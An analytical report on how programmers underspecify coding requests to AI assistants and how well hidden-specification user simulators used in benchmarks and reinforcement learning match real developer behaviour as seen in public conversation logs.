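# How programmers specify coding tasks to AI assistants, compared with simulated users that hold a hidden specification

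## What it means to specify a coding task, and why developers are simulated

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write, change and explain software in response to requests in ordinary language. A programmer types a request, looks at the response, and types again. One continuous exchange, with any resulting code changes, is a session, and its first message is the opening request. Researchers need many sessions to train and compare assistants, more than working programmers can easily supply, so they often use a second language model, called a user simulator, in place of the programmer. One common kind, the hidden-specification simulator, has a complete description of the wanted program, which the assistant cannot see, and reveals parts of it in conversation. This kind of simulator is cheap to run and makes the finished code easy to grade. This report examines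 whether programmers behave like it.

### Five things a request leaves out

A specification is everything a program must do to count as what the user wanted. Hardly anyone writes one out in full. Take a constructed example, which comes from no real log. A developer asks an assistant to "remove duplicate customer records". The developer also wants the program to do five things that the request does not mention:

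- match email addresses without regard to capital letters
- keep the newest of several matching records
- leave the surviving records in their original order
- keep every record that has no email address
- return a new list and leave the old one alone

Suppose the list has four records. Ann appears twice, in 2021 with her email address in lower case and in 2024 with a capital A. Bob and Carla gave no address. Under the specification, the correct output is Ann's 2024 record, Bob's record and Carla's. A sensible program that compares addresses letter by letter and keeps the first record for each would return both of Ann's records and Bob's, because it treats Ann's two addresses as different and the two blank addresses as the same. Both outputs have three records, so a developer who checks only the count won't notice the error.

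The request is underspecified because it leaves open a choice that will affect whether the user accepts the code or the tests pass. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term similarly, as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The word "essential" excludes details such as variable names, which the request also leaves open but nobody will reject the code over. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, offers a workable rule: a requirement is explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it, and implicit otherwise. All five requirements above are implicit, but they aren't optional. Few people would read "remove duplicates" as permission to delete Carla.

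Asking the developer to judge every program would be slow, so researchers use hidden unit tests to decide whether the final code is correct. These are small automatic checks that the assistant can't see. One test might feed in the four records and check that Carla comes out again. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

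Tests are a stand-in for the specification, and sometimes a poor one, because a request can be complete enough for the person who wrote it but still omit details that the tests require. OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 problems from the benchmark's vetted version that its o3 model did not consistently solve. In 35.5% of them the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the problem description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name absent from the description, so valid solutions that used any other name failed. The shares are presumably lower across the whole benchmark, since this sample included only problems that a strong model struggled with.

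Suppose a developer leaves out five requirements, and the assistant asks nothing and guesses each one correctly with probability 1/2, independently of the others. It gets all five right with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If the developer reveals three, the assistant has only two left to guess, and the probability rises to (1/2)², or 1 in 4. The average number of requirements met rises much less, from 2.5 to 4. The chance of success rises eightfold because the grading gives no credit to a program that misses even one requirement.

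Both assumptions, even odds on each guess and independence between guesses, are rough. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. The tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, so the numbers don't transfer directly to writing programs, and today's models are much stronger. But the rule about blank addresses is a conditional requirement, the kind those models had the most trouble guessing. Independence is the shakier assumption. An assistant that accounts for blank addresses will probably account for capital letters too, and this clustering of correct guesses makes the chance of getting all five better than 1 in 32. If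 the guesses all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 1 in 2.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Each task has about five tested requirements and counts as completed only if every test passes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks from the incomplete request alone, 49% when it could ask a client questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Missing information therefore accounts for most of the failures when the model had only the incomplete request, but it still failed a quarter of the tasks with the full requirements. The client was a language model that had the complete requirements, so the 49% measures how much answers help when the model gets them. How a paying client would have answered remains unknown.

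The same tests can also train an assistant. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. A terminal reward is a score given once, at the end of the conversation, here for passing the hidden unit tests. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows up to ten rounds of conversation about a Python function, then runs ten hidden tests and awards 0 or 1. An assistant that asks three good questions but gets the last detail wrong receives the same zero as one that asks nothing. Over thousands of conversations, training still favours good questions because they raise the chance of passing from 1 in 32 to 1 in 4, but they do so only because the simulated developer answers them. The assistant therefore learns whatever gets information out of the simulator, which may or may not work on a person.

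### What the assistant can see for itself

How much a request leaves open also depends on what other information the assistant has. A browser chat assistant has the least, because it receives only what the user types or pastes. It replies with text that, according to Anthropic's glossary, the user must then apply by hand. If the user sends only the four words about customer records, nothing in the assistant's input shows that the records contain email addresses.

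An editor assistant works inside the developer's code editor and has access to the project. According to Microsoft, Copilot in Visual Studio automatically receives the open file and any selected text. If that file contains an older clean-up function that returns a new list, the assistant can infer the fifth requirement from it, even though nobody has stated it.

A coding agent reads, edits and runs code by itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what Claude Code can access once a developer starts it in a project folder: the files in the folder, any command the developer could run in the terminal, and the state of git, the system that records changes to the code. If told to fix the failing tests, it can run them to find out which ones fail. Given the customer request, it could find the blank addresses before writing any code, but only if it opens the data. It cannot find a preference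 for the newest record if the developer never wrote it down.

These tools now overlap. Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents* describes agents inside the VS Code editor that search the project, read files and run commands, so they are both editor assistants and coding agents. The distinction still helps in interpreting evidence. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, excluded command-line agents from their study of editor sessions partly because users give such agents a high-level task to plan and carry out, whereas editor users converse turn by turn. A short request to a coding agent may leave less open than a long one to browser chat, because the agent can read the project.

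### Why researchers simulate the developer

The case for simulating users is older than coding assistants. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) made it in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* for spoken dialogue systems, such as those that book flights by voice. To compare two ways of running a conversation, designers had to recruit enough people for a statistically significant result, which was expensive and slowed each round of improvement.

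Developers are also expensive to study. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, paid developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects with and without AI, and got data from 57 people on just over 800 tasks. An earlier round had paid $150 an hour. Recruitment became harder because many developers would no longer give up AI for half their work. That problem is specific to METR's design, but the pay and scale are a fair guide to the cost of studying developers. Zhou and colleagues generated 15,000 conversations to train an assistant on Python functions. If each conversation took ten minutes, human developers would have needed 2,500 hours, which would cost $125,000 at $50 an hour. A new version of the assistant would behave differently, so it would require new conversations.

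Comparisons with live users are expensive, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are also difficult to repeat. A developer who has solved a task with one assistant brings that experience to the next assistant. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says that researchers choose between human studies that do not scale and benchmarks with no human in them, and that machine learning researchers have mostly chosen the benchmarks. A simulator lets them include a simulated user in a benchmark at a price they can afford.

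Recorded sessions can't fully replace simulated developers, because each recorded reply responds to what the old assistant did. Many real sessions are public, and it would be simple to send a developer's old messages to a new assistant one after another, but the messages may not fit what the new assistant does. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who objects because an agent committed a change too early, that is, saved it into the project's history before the user was ready. If the new agent waits, the objection makes no sense. The real user would have written something else, which the recording does not contain.

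Recordings have a further limitation when used for training. Schatzmann and colleagues observed that the best way to run a conversation may not occur in any fixed collection of recordings, however large, in which case a system that only studies recordings cannot learn it. A simulator's advantage is that it can reply to moves no assistant has made before. These replies are hard to check, though, because once the new conversation departs from the recorded one, there is no human reply to compare them with.

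### The same task with two developers

In the customer records example, the task goes first to a simulated developer whose instructions contain all five requirements. When the assistant asks, the simulated developer says that two addresses that differ only in capital letters belong to the same customer, that the newest record should stay, and that the order should not change. The assistant then writes the program without asking about blank addresses or about changing the old list, although the simulated developer would have answered both questions immediately and correctly. The assistant therefore has to guess on both points, and it passes 1 time in 4.

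A real developer might instead start by pasting a function from the project and complaining that Ann is still in there twice. The function drops a record only when it matches an earlier one in every field, and it returns a new list, so the assistant learns one requirement from the code without asking. It guesses that the two Anns differ in something trivial such as capital letters, and rewrites the function to compare addresses in lower case. When the developer runs it, Ann appears once, but the developer then finds that the customer page is missing Carla and every other customer without an address except Bob. The developer writes back to ask where they went, having only now thought of the fourth requirement. The new function has also kept Ann's 2021 record, which the developer may never notice. The session then ends with the developer satisfied, even though the code would fail the hidden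 tests.

If the assistant had asked about blank addresses at the start, this developer could probably have answered, perhaps after looking at the data. But the developer would have formed the answer only when prompted, whereas a simulated user with a hidden specification already has it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in *SWEET-RL* that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the finished product, but they accept a simulator with a complete reference solution because it makes the results more reliable.

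The second conversation is also invented, but it is plausible. Tang and colleagues describe work with editor assistants as "progressive specification", and in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, users push back on the agent's output in nearly half of their turns. Corrections don't always add requirements, so that figure alone is limited evidence. A difference between simulated and real developers would not necessarily do harm, since a question about capital letters is a good one to ask either of them. The worry is that an assistant might learn to question people who have no answers yet, or get no practice in reading a pasted function for clues.

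Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, describe two risks of simulating users. A simulator that leaves out parts of the task makes assistants appear to fail when the simulator is at fault, and one that behaves unlike real users may produce conclusions that do not hold for them. The questions are therefore which differences between human and simulated developers are real, how large they are, and whether they affect how an assistant scores or what it learns.

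## Write down what the simulated developer assumes

A simulated developer follows its prompt, so its assumptions about real developers should be in the prompt. Tomlin notes in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that benchmark builders typically prompt a language model with a goal (exchange these shoes for a larger size) and a policy for behavior (be concise). In a hidden-specification simulator, the goal is the specification, and the policy is mostly a rule for when to reveal parts of it. The three coding simulators below follow quite different rules.

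### Reference code that answers questions

SWEET-RL (March 2025) includes a backend programming task in which the assistant has to write a Python function. The assistant starts with a short description and the function's signature, the line of code that gives its name and inputs. One example in the paper is a function that processes events and interactions in Renesmee's life and returns a summary. (Renesmee is a character in the *Twilight* novels.) The assistant can't tell from the description which interactions count or what the summary should contain, so it has to ask.

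The simulated developer has the reference code, a finished function that the assistant cannot see. It answers questions by explaining what that code does, but it may not write code. The hidden tests then determine the score.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to generate these tasks rather than collecting them from developers. Nobody wanted the function before its reference code existed, so whatever the code does counts as what the developer wants. Suppose the model wrote a function that skips events without a date. A person who wanted a summary of Renesmee's life might never have considered undated events and, if asked, might well say that either way is fine. The simulated developer would say that the function should skip them, and a program that includes them would fail if any test contained an undated event.

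The reference code is also used in training. A single score at the end of ten rounds does little to show which question helped, so SWEET-RL adds a second model, the critic, which scores each turn using information the assistant lacks, including the reference solution. This raised success by 6 percentage points over other methods for training on whole conversations, and it let a small Llama model match or exceed GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. But the critic gives credit to questions that move the assistant towards code that already exists, and none for helping a developer decide what they want.

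### An instruction cut into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split a complete written instruction into pieces called "shards". They treat an instruction as a primary intent and a set of clarifications that together determine the correct output. The first shard states the intent, and each of the others adds one clarification.

The shards must preserve everything the task needs and stay close to the original wording. All but the first must also make sense in any order. This excludes much of what people type in a real conversation, such as "No, put that back", which can only be understood after the change it refers to.

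GPT-4o did the cutting and rewording. To check that no information was lost, Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with the original instruction, ten with the shards joined into one message, and ten with the joined shards in random order. They kept a task only if both joined versions scored at least 80% as well as the original. For instance, if the original passed in 9 of 10 runs, each joined version had to pass in at least 8. Two of the researchers then reviewed every sharded instruction by hand.

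The check compares the shards with the original instruction, so it would miss a requirement that both leave out. This is a small worry for the code tasks. Four of the 15 models tested scored above 96% with the original instruction, so the instructions and the tests evidently agree. But the tasks are a selected group from two benchmarks of short Python problems, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Only 45 of HumanEval's 164 problems were used, because the rest were too simple to yield enough shards.

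The customer records task would split into six shards, one for the request to remove duplicates and one for each of the five requirements. The simulated developer, played by GPT-4o-mini, opens with the request. At each later turn it reveals at most one more shard, choosing whichever fits the conversation best and rewording it to sound natural. If the assistant asks which of two matching records to keep, the developer tells it to keep the newer one. If the assistant sends a program without asking anything, the developer still reveals another requirement, such as keeping customers who have no email address. The conversation ends when an attempt passes the tests or the shards run out.

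An assistant that never asks a question therefore still receives all five requirements by the developer's sixth message. This makes sharding better for testing whether an assistant can combine information that arrives in pieces than for testing whether it asks good questions, which it does poorly. The models of spring 2025 could not combine the pieces reliably. Across six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the information came in shards. On code, GPT-4.1 went from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.4 to 68.1. When the 15 models received all the shards in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so splitting the text lowered scores only slightly by itself.

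Laban and colleagues also inspected 200 simulated conversations by hand. In the code task, 94.9% of the simulated developer's messages revealed exactly one shard in full. The simulator therefore follows its rule, but the inspection didn't test whether real developers do.

### A user who knows exactly what is needed

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues train an assistant to predict how the user will reply to a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. Their coding tasks come from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that combine several software libraries. The opening request includes the function's signature and the libraries to load, but omits the description of what the function must do. The simulated user, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, has that description.

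Zeng and colleagues tell the simulator "You know exactly what you need" and present the specification as the simulator's own. The simulator must not reveal the whole specification at once. It has to answer every part of a direct question, leave out unrelated requirements, and write neither code nor pseudocode. If the assistant asks about something the specification doesn't cover, the simulator replies that it has no further requirement. SWEET-RL's reference code gives a simulator less reason to reply that way, because the code does something with every input.

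This simulated developer also reviews code. When the assistant shows a program, the simulator compares it with the specification and describes the most important mismatch, or replies "ok" if it finds none. It cannot run the program and must not pretend to have run it. This is closer to the developer who asked where Carla had gone, but that developer had noticed a customer missing from a page, while the simulator checks the code against a complete list of requirements.

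The grading is also gentler, because the assistant's reward is the fraction of tests passed minus a penalty for the user's effort that can't exceed 0.01 for the whole conversation. On a task with five tests, passing one more test adds 0.2 to the reward, which is 20 times the largest possible penalty. The penalty still has some influence, because training compares four conversations about the same task with each other. When all four pass the same number of tests, effort alone determines which conversations training favours. In coding conversations that continued past the assistant's first message, the simulated developer wrote an average of 2.57 replies with the penalty and 2.98 without it.

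After training, only 2.9% of the assistant's decisions on coding tasks were to ask a question, and about 70% were to write a draft. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low share of questions to the opening request, which fixes the signature and leaves only a few behaviours to infer. The code review probably contributes too, because any draft brings back the most important correction, which leaves the assistant little reason to ask. When Zeng and colleagues raised the share of questions to 20.6%, the coding score fell from 51.1 to 48.9, a drop smaller than the standard error of either score. Scores also fell in their five other comparisons of this kind, so the effect is probably negative, but its size on coding tasks is unknown.

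### The model they share

All three simulators fit one formal model, with some differences in the reward. Let S be the specification, written as a set of requirements. Let hₜ be the conversation up to turn t, including whatever the assistant has just sent, and let D be the rule by which the simulator decides what to disclose. Then:

- Rₜ = D(S, hₜ) is the set of requirements that the simulator reveals at turn t
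- Kₜ = R₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₜ is everything revealed so far, and it is always a subset of S
- the reward is 1 if the final code passes every test in T(S), the tests derived from S, and 0 otherwise

The simulators differ mainly in D. In SWEET-RL, D returns whatever the assistant asked about. In the sharded conversations, it returns at most one requirement per turn until Kₜ = S. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, it returns the answer to a question or, if the assistant has shown code, the requirement that the code most seriously violates.

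When the assistant submits, it has to guess whatever is in S but not in Kₜ, which is why three answers in the customer task raised its chance of passing eightfold. Asking helps less under the fractional score used by Zeng and colleagues. With one test per requirement, the same three answers raise the expected fraction of tests passed only from 0.5 to 0.8, because missing one requirement no longer loses the credit for the other four.

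The sharded conversations also differ from the model in that they end as soon as an attempt passes, whereas a real developer gets no automatic signal that the code is right. Under this rule, the assistant may get several tries, and it never breaks a correct program by continuing to edit it.

S has no subscript in any of these formulas, so it is the same at turn 10 as at turn 0. Kₜ can therefore only grow, and an answer given at one turn remains correct at every later turn.

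### A specification that changes with what the assistant shows

Now suppose that the specification can change during the session:

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, aₜ, eₜ)

Here aₜ is what the assistant shows at turn t, and eₜ is anything the developer learns elsewhere, for example by running the program or talking to a colleague. At the last turn, N, the developer accepts the code if it satisfies S_N, or at least the parts of S_N that the developer can check.

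In the customer task, suppose the developer has asked the assistant to keep the newest of several matching records. The assistant's program keeps Ann's 2024 record, and the developer notices that it lacks the phone number in her 2021 record. The developer decides to merge the two. "Keep the newest" is then no longer part of the specification, even though the developer gave it as a direct and honest answer. The specification can't change this way under the fixed model, so an assistant trained with that model gets no practice in dropping an old requirement when a new one conflicts with it.

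If the developer's answers may change later, asking questions early is also less useful, and showing a rough version early is more useful. The rough version lets the developer change course before the assistant has built much on the old plan.

Grading becomes much harder if S_N depends on what the assistant showed, because two assistants given the same opening request may have to satisfy different specifications. If another assistant had asked about phone numbers at the start, or shown the output in a form that hid the gap, the developer would have ended up wanting something else. One set of hidden tests cannot fairly grade both assistants. This problem may be a better reason for holding S fixed than the cost of human developers, and it is hard to see how an automatic benchmark could avoid it entirely.

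Carla's disappearance is a milder case than the phone number. The developer would presumably have objected to losing her at any point, but hadn't thought of it. Here one could keep S fixed and say that the developer starts out aware of only a subset U, which grows as the program makes mistakes. The three simulated developers have U = S from the start.

These cases are difficult to tell apart in a log, which shows when the developer typed a requirement but not when they thought of it. If a requirement first appears in the fourth message, the developer may have changed their mind, just discovered it, or known it all along and not bothered to mention it. Sometimes the wording helps ("actually, let's merge them instead"), but often there is no such clue.

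### Eight assumptions to check

These simulators are built on other assumptions besides a fixed S. The table lists them as claims about developers and shows which simulators rely on each.

| Assumption | SWEET-RL | Laban and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is complete | Yes, the reference code settles every case | Yes, the shards preserve the whole instruction | Mostly, but the simulator can say that it has no further requirement |
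| It never changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user knows all of it from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes, in so many words |
| The tests agree with it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's answers are accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the simulator may admit doubt about code it reads |
| Information comes mainly on request | Yes | No, requirements arrive whether or not the assistant asks | Partly, since showing code also brings a correction |
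| The user pastes nothing | Yes | Yes, in the code task | Yes |
| The user's patience lasts until the limit | Yes, for 10 rounds | Yes, until the shards run out | Yes, for 6 rounds |

Some of these claims are easy to check against logs of real developers. The messages show whether developers paste code and whether they state requirements without being asked. Unprompted requirements would count against the assumption that developers give information mainly on request.

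Patience is harder to judge from logs. A developer who stops after three messages may be satisfied, may have given up, or may have finished the job by hand. Accuracy is harder still, because a log has no hidden specification to compare an answer with. If a later message contradicts an earlier one, something was wrong or has changed, but you need the surrounding conversation to tell which. Agreement with the tests mostly can't be judged from logs, because few developers write a full set of tests for a chat session. Audits of benchmarks, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, provide better evidence on this.

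Real developers who don't fit these assumptions can make the assistant's work harder or easier than it is in the simulation. A developer who answers inaccurately or loses patience makes it harder, while one who pastes the existing function makes it easier, because the code may settle several requirements at once. A single score for the simulator's realism would let these differences cancel out, although an assistant needs different skills to handle each.

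### How far the sharding authors' defence goes

Laban and colleagues present their simulation as a way to study the behaviour of models rather than users, and they write that its conversations are not representative of how people talk to AI. Their simulated user always supplies everything the task requires, never misunderstands a term and never gives up in frustration. They consider these conditions benign and expect real losses to be larger than the ones they measured.

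This is a sound defence of the main finding. The same model did much worse when the same information arrived over several messages, and that would be true even if no developer had ever released requirements one at a time. Laban and colleagues also tested the most artificial feature of the set-up, the size of the pieces. They divided each of 31 instructions into anything from two to eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two shards.

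The prediction that real losses are larger is more doubtful. Real developers also help in ways that the simulation excludes, such as pasting error messages and sometimes repeating themselves. In a further experiment, Laban and colleagues added a last message that restated every requirement, and GPT-4o's average over four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start. They advise users to do something similar by hand, collecting the requirements and taking them to a new conversation, and they mention reports that users of the code editor Cursor already start new conversations often. Developers with such habits might lose less than the simulation suggests. Only data from real sessions could show whether that outweighs the misunderstandings and the frustration.

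The defence is weaker when researchers use a simulator of this kind for training. Readers can interpret test results from an unrealistic simulator with caution, but training adapts the assistant to the simulator, and users then get that assistant. The benign features that made the measured loss conservative are a drawback in training. An assistant that has practised only with accurate developers has had no reason to learn to doubt an answer, and one that has practised with perfect code reviewers can rely on them to find its mistakes.

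In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, the dependence on the simulator is unusually direct because the assistant is trained to predict the simulator's replies. On coding tasks, the overlap in wording between predicted and actual replies rose from 14.0 to 43.8 out of 100. The assistant got better at predicting a Qwen3 model that plays a developer, but nobody knows yet whether it also got better at predicting human developers. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

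The best direct evidence that this kind of training can fail comes from ordinary chat. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, kept everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the results. A copy trained with a language model prompted to role-play a user earned higher rewards from that simulator, but won only 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. Another copy, trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages that real people sent to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, won 58.1%. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training conversations. Role-playing models give predictable replies, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

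The result is less clear for programming. On WildBench, an automated benchmark built from real chats, the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better on most kinds of task, but the difference on coding and debugging was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so the score depends mainly on problem-solving ability and less on how the assistant deals with the user.

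That explanation is plausible for WildBench, which gives the assistant a recorded conversation and grades only its next response, so nobody answers if the assistant asks a question. When the specification is hidden, the correct answer depends on what the assistant finds out. The lack of a difference on coding is therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant that has learned to question a simulator can also question a developer.

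## Choose logs of real developers, and know whom they leave out

Public logs of real sessions can test several of these assumptions. Developers have made their conversations with AI public by posting links to ChatGPT conversations, using a free chatbot that publishes its transcripts, committing saved chats along with their code, and installing a tool that records coding agents. Each of these methods attracts different people, and some sessions never appear in any log, so comparing a simulated developer with a log requires knowing whom the log represents.

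### How the conversations became public

In late May 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users share a conversation through a link. *DevGPT* (Xiao, Treude and colleagues, 2024) collects links that people posted on GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code, and on the technology forum Hacker News, in nine snapshots taken between July and October 2023. The 12 October snapshot has 4,733 links to 3,794 different conversations, with 29,778 prompts and their answers.

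These conversations differ a great deal depending on where someone posted the link. Links in code files supply 77% of the prompts, but fewer than half of the accessible conversations they lead to contain any code. Among those linked from commit messages, the notes developers write when they save a change to a project, 97% contain code. The commit conversations are also shorter, with about three prompts each, compared with nine for code files. Commit links are a better starting point for anyone looking for programming requests, although there are only 694 of them.

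Das, Mondal and Roy (2024), in *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, extended the collection for GitHub issues, the threads where a project's members discuss bugs and proposed features. They found 1,152 conversations in 1,012 issues, posted between May 2023 and August 2024. They left out 177 issues with dead links, 197 conversations that Google Translate could not handle, and all projects not written in one of six popular programming languages. The thread around each link shows the developer's problem. For the 360 issues with commits attached, researchers can also check whether ChatGPT's code went into the project.

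Shared links contain only what someone chose to post. The project behind *WildChat* (2024) instead gave people free access to ChatGPT models through a browser chat if they agreed to have their transcripts collected. Its first release has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one has 3.2 million, up to July 2025. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) point out that the users in the first release had no accounts, and that the assistant could not open files, browse the web, run code or remember earlier conversations.

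Researchers often pair WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using the dataset because the Arena encourages people to treat the comparison as a game. A visitor who wants to see which model is better may type a programming puzzle without intending to use the answer.

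Sessions with editor assistants come from SpecStory, a tool that automatically saves chats as text files in the project folder. Some developers publish these files on GitHub along with their code. On 4 March 2026, Tang and colleagues searched GitHub for them and found sessions going back to September 2024. They removed 3,512 duplicates, over half of them one developer's backup copies, and 1,705 sessions with command-line agents. The final set has 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, by 899 developers in 1,300 projects.

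*SWE-chat* is the largest of these logs for coding agents. It draws on a tool from Entire.io that records each session on a separate branch of the project and links it to the resulting commits. Developers have to switch the recording on, and the dataset includes only public projects whose licences allow redistribution. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 589 developers in 707 projects. About 85% of the data in the April version came from Claude Code, so the log describes Claude Code users much better than users of coding agents in general.

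### How much of WildChat is about code

WildChat covers every topic, so each study of programming has to decide which conversations count. The estimates run from about 1% to 18%.

| Count | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversations that match the name or file extension of one of 20 programming languages | 1.2% |
| *WildChat* | Opening prompts that an automatic classifier labels as coding, in 1,000 English conversations | 6.7% |
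| Washington Post | Queries that fit "coding" better than homework help or another category, in a sample of 458 | 7% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Conversations with a code block in any message, from the user or the assistant | 8.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Conversations in which the assistant sends a code block labelled with a language | 18.4% |

The highest figure comes from CodeChat, a dataset that Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) built from the 3.2-million release and describe in *Developer-LLM Conversations*. It includes 587,568 conversations that contain a code block, which is text that the model sets apart from the rest of its answer, usually with a label such as "python". This rule can include conversations that have nothing to do with programming, such as a request for a list of holiday destinations in JSON, a format for storing data. JSON ties with Python as the most common label, at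 20%.

The classifier behind the 6.7% uses only the topic of the first message, so a conversation that starts with a question about statistics and ends with a Python script would probably not count. The 6.7% presumably also leaves out some programming homework, because homework help is a separate category. It makes up another 18% in the Washington Post's figures, which Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots?*.

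In the customer records example, whether a conversation is included can depend on both the selection rule and the model's reply. Suppose someone types "remove duplicate customer records" into the WildChat site. CodeChat includes the conversation if the model answers with a Python program, but not if the model asks which of two matching records to keep and the user then leaves. The request doesn't name a programming language, so a search for language names would miss the conversation unless one appeared elsewhere in it.

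Both rules can bias a measure of underspecification downwards. CodeChat leaves out some requests that were so vague that the assistant never wrote any code. There may be few of these, since a model can nearly always guess at something. The search for language names probably has a larger effect, because a request that mentions Python already specifies the language, which other requests leave open.

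Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, used that search to build the merged LMSYS-WildChat set of 60,949 conversations. About 80% comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and only 12,198 conversations come from WildChat. That is surprisingly few, because O'Brien and colleagues found Python code blocks in 23,382 WildChat conversations, and a full-text search for "Python" should have caught all of them. Presumably Zhang, Zhang and colleagues searched only part of each conversation.

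Many of the 60,949 conversations also mixed several topics or had little to do with code. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to split them by topic, then filtered them again, which left 66,371 pieces. They studied 378 of these closely. Splitting makes it easier to follow one task from start to finish, but it removes the evidence of how people move between tasks, and a piece from the middle of a conversation has no true opening request.

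The choice of rule doesn't explain the whole gap between 6.7% and 18.4%. O'Brien and colleagues used a broader rule than Zhong and colleagues, counting code from either side, but their share was less than half as large. They worked with the first release. If the later release contains the first one, more than a fifth of the added conversations must include code. The kind of code also changed. In the first release, JSON appeared in at most 5,000 of the 90,290 code conversations. People may have started using chatbots differently, or different people (or automated scripts) may have come to the site. It is hard to tell because the users are anonymous.

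Conversation length also depends on how the logs are filtered. In CodeChat, 81% of conversations have one prompt and one answer, and the average is about 1.9 prompts. O'Brien and colleagues selected English conversations with Python code from the same website, and these average 3.5 prompts. A researcher studying whether developers add requirements late in a conversation would find much more material in the second set.

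CodeChat has about 155 times as many unique conversations as DevGPT. Zhong and colleagues' figures give a ratio of only 20 because they list DevGPT's 29,778 prompts as conversations.

### What changed in SWE-chat between April and September

Figures from SWE-chat depend on the version. SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat* lists 5,851 sessions in 205 projects for the April release, which had about 63,000 prompts. By September, the dataset had three times as many sessions and 3.6 times as many prompts, so the average session went from about 11 prompts to about 13.

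Several results changed between the April and September data. Users pushed back in 39% of turns in April and 46% in September, or 44% and 50% if interruptions of the agent are included. The agent wrote practically all the committed code in just over 40% of sessions towards the end of the April data, and in more than 50% in recent months. The largest change was in how many vulnerabilities these sessions introduced per line, which fell from about nine times the rate of code that humans wrote themselves in April to 3.8 times in September.

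The increase in pushback probably has more to do with the mix of projects or with the labelling, which a language model does, than with developers becoming harder to please. In the September version, the rates of pushback and interruption stay fairly steady from January to September. In the April validation, the chosen model agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback at all, so a change in labelling could easily produce the seven-point difference between the two versions.

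The published instructions for the labelling model define "correction" to include supplying missing context, clearing up a misunderstanding, pointing out a factual error, and changing the requirements or direction. A simulator with a fixed specification can do all of these except change the requirements. The April dataset card lists a separate label for changed requirements, which would be more useful for testing the assumption that the specification is fixed. Researchers who have only the broader label would need to reread the corrections to find those changes.

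### Who is missing, and which way it tilts the results

The people and sessions missing from each log could raise or lower the measured share of opening requests that are underspecified.

Conversations that developers share by link probably make requests look more complete than they usually are. People sometimes share a conversation because the answer was ridiculous, but a developer who links to one in a commit message is usually showing the source of code that somebody decided to keep, so the conversation is likely to have gone well. People may also delete the conversations that embarrass them.

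It is unclear whether requests in WildChat are more or less complete than those of professional developers. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody can confirm the users' professions, although papers often call them developers. A student who pastes in an assignment may send a more complete request than most professionals do, because a teacher has already written the specification. A beginner who doesn't know what a program needs will send a vaguer one. People with confidential code have good reason to avoid the site. However, WildChat records a conversation whether or not the user does anything with the answer, so it keeps failures that other logs can lose.

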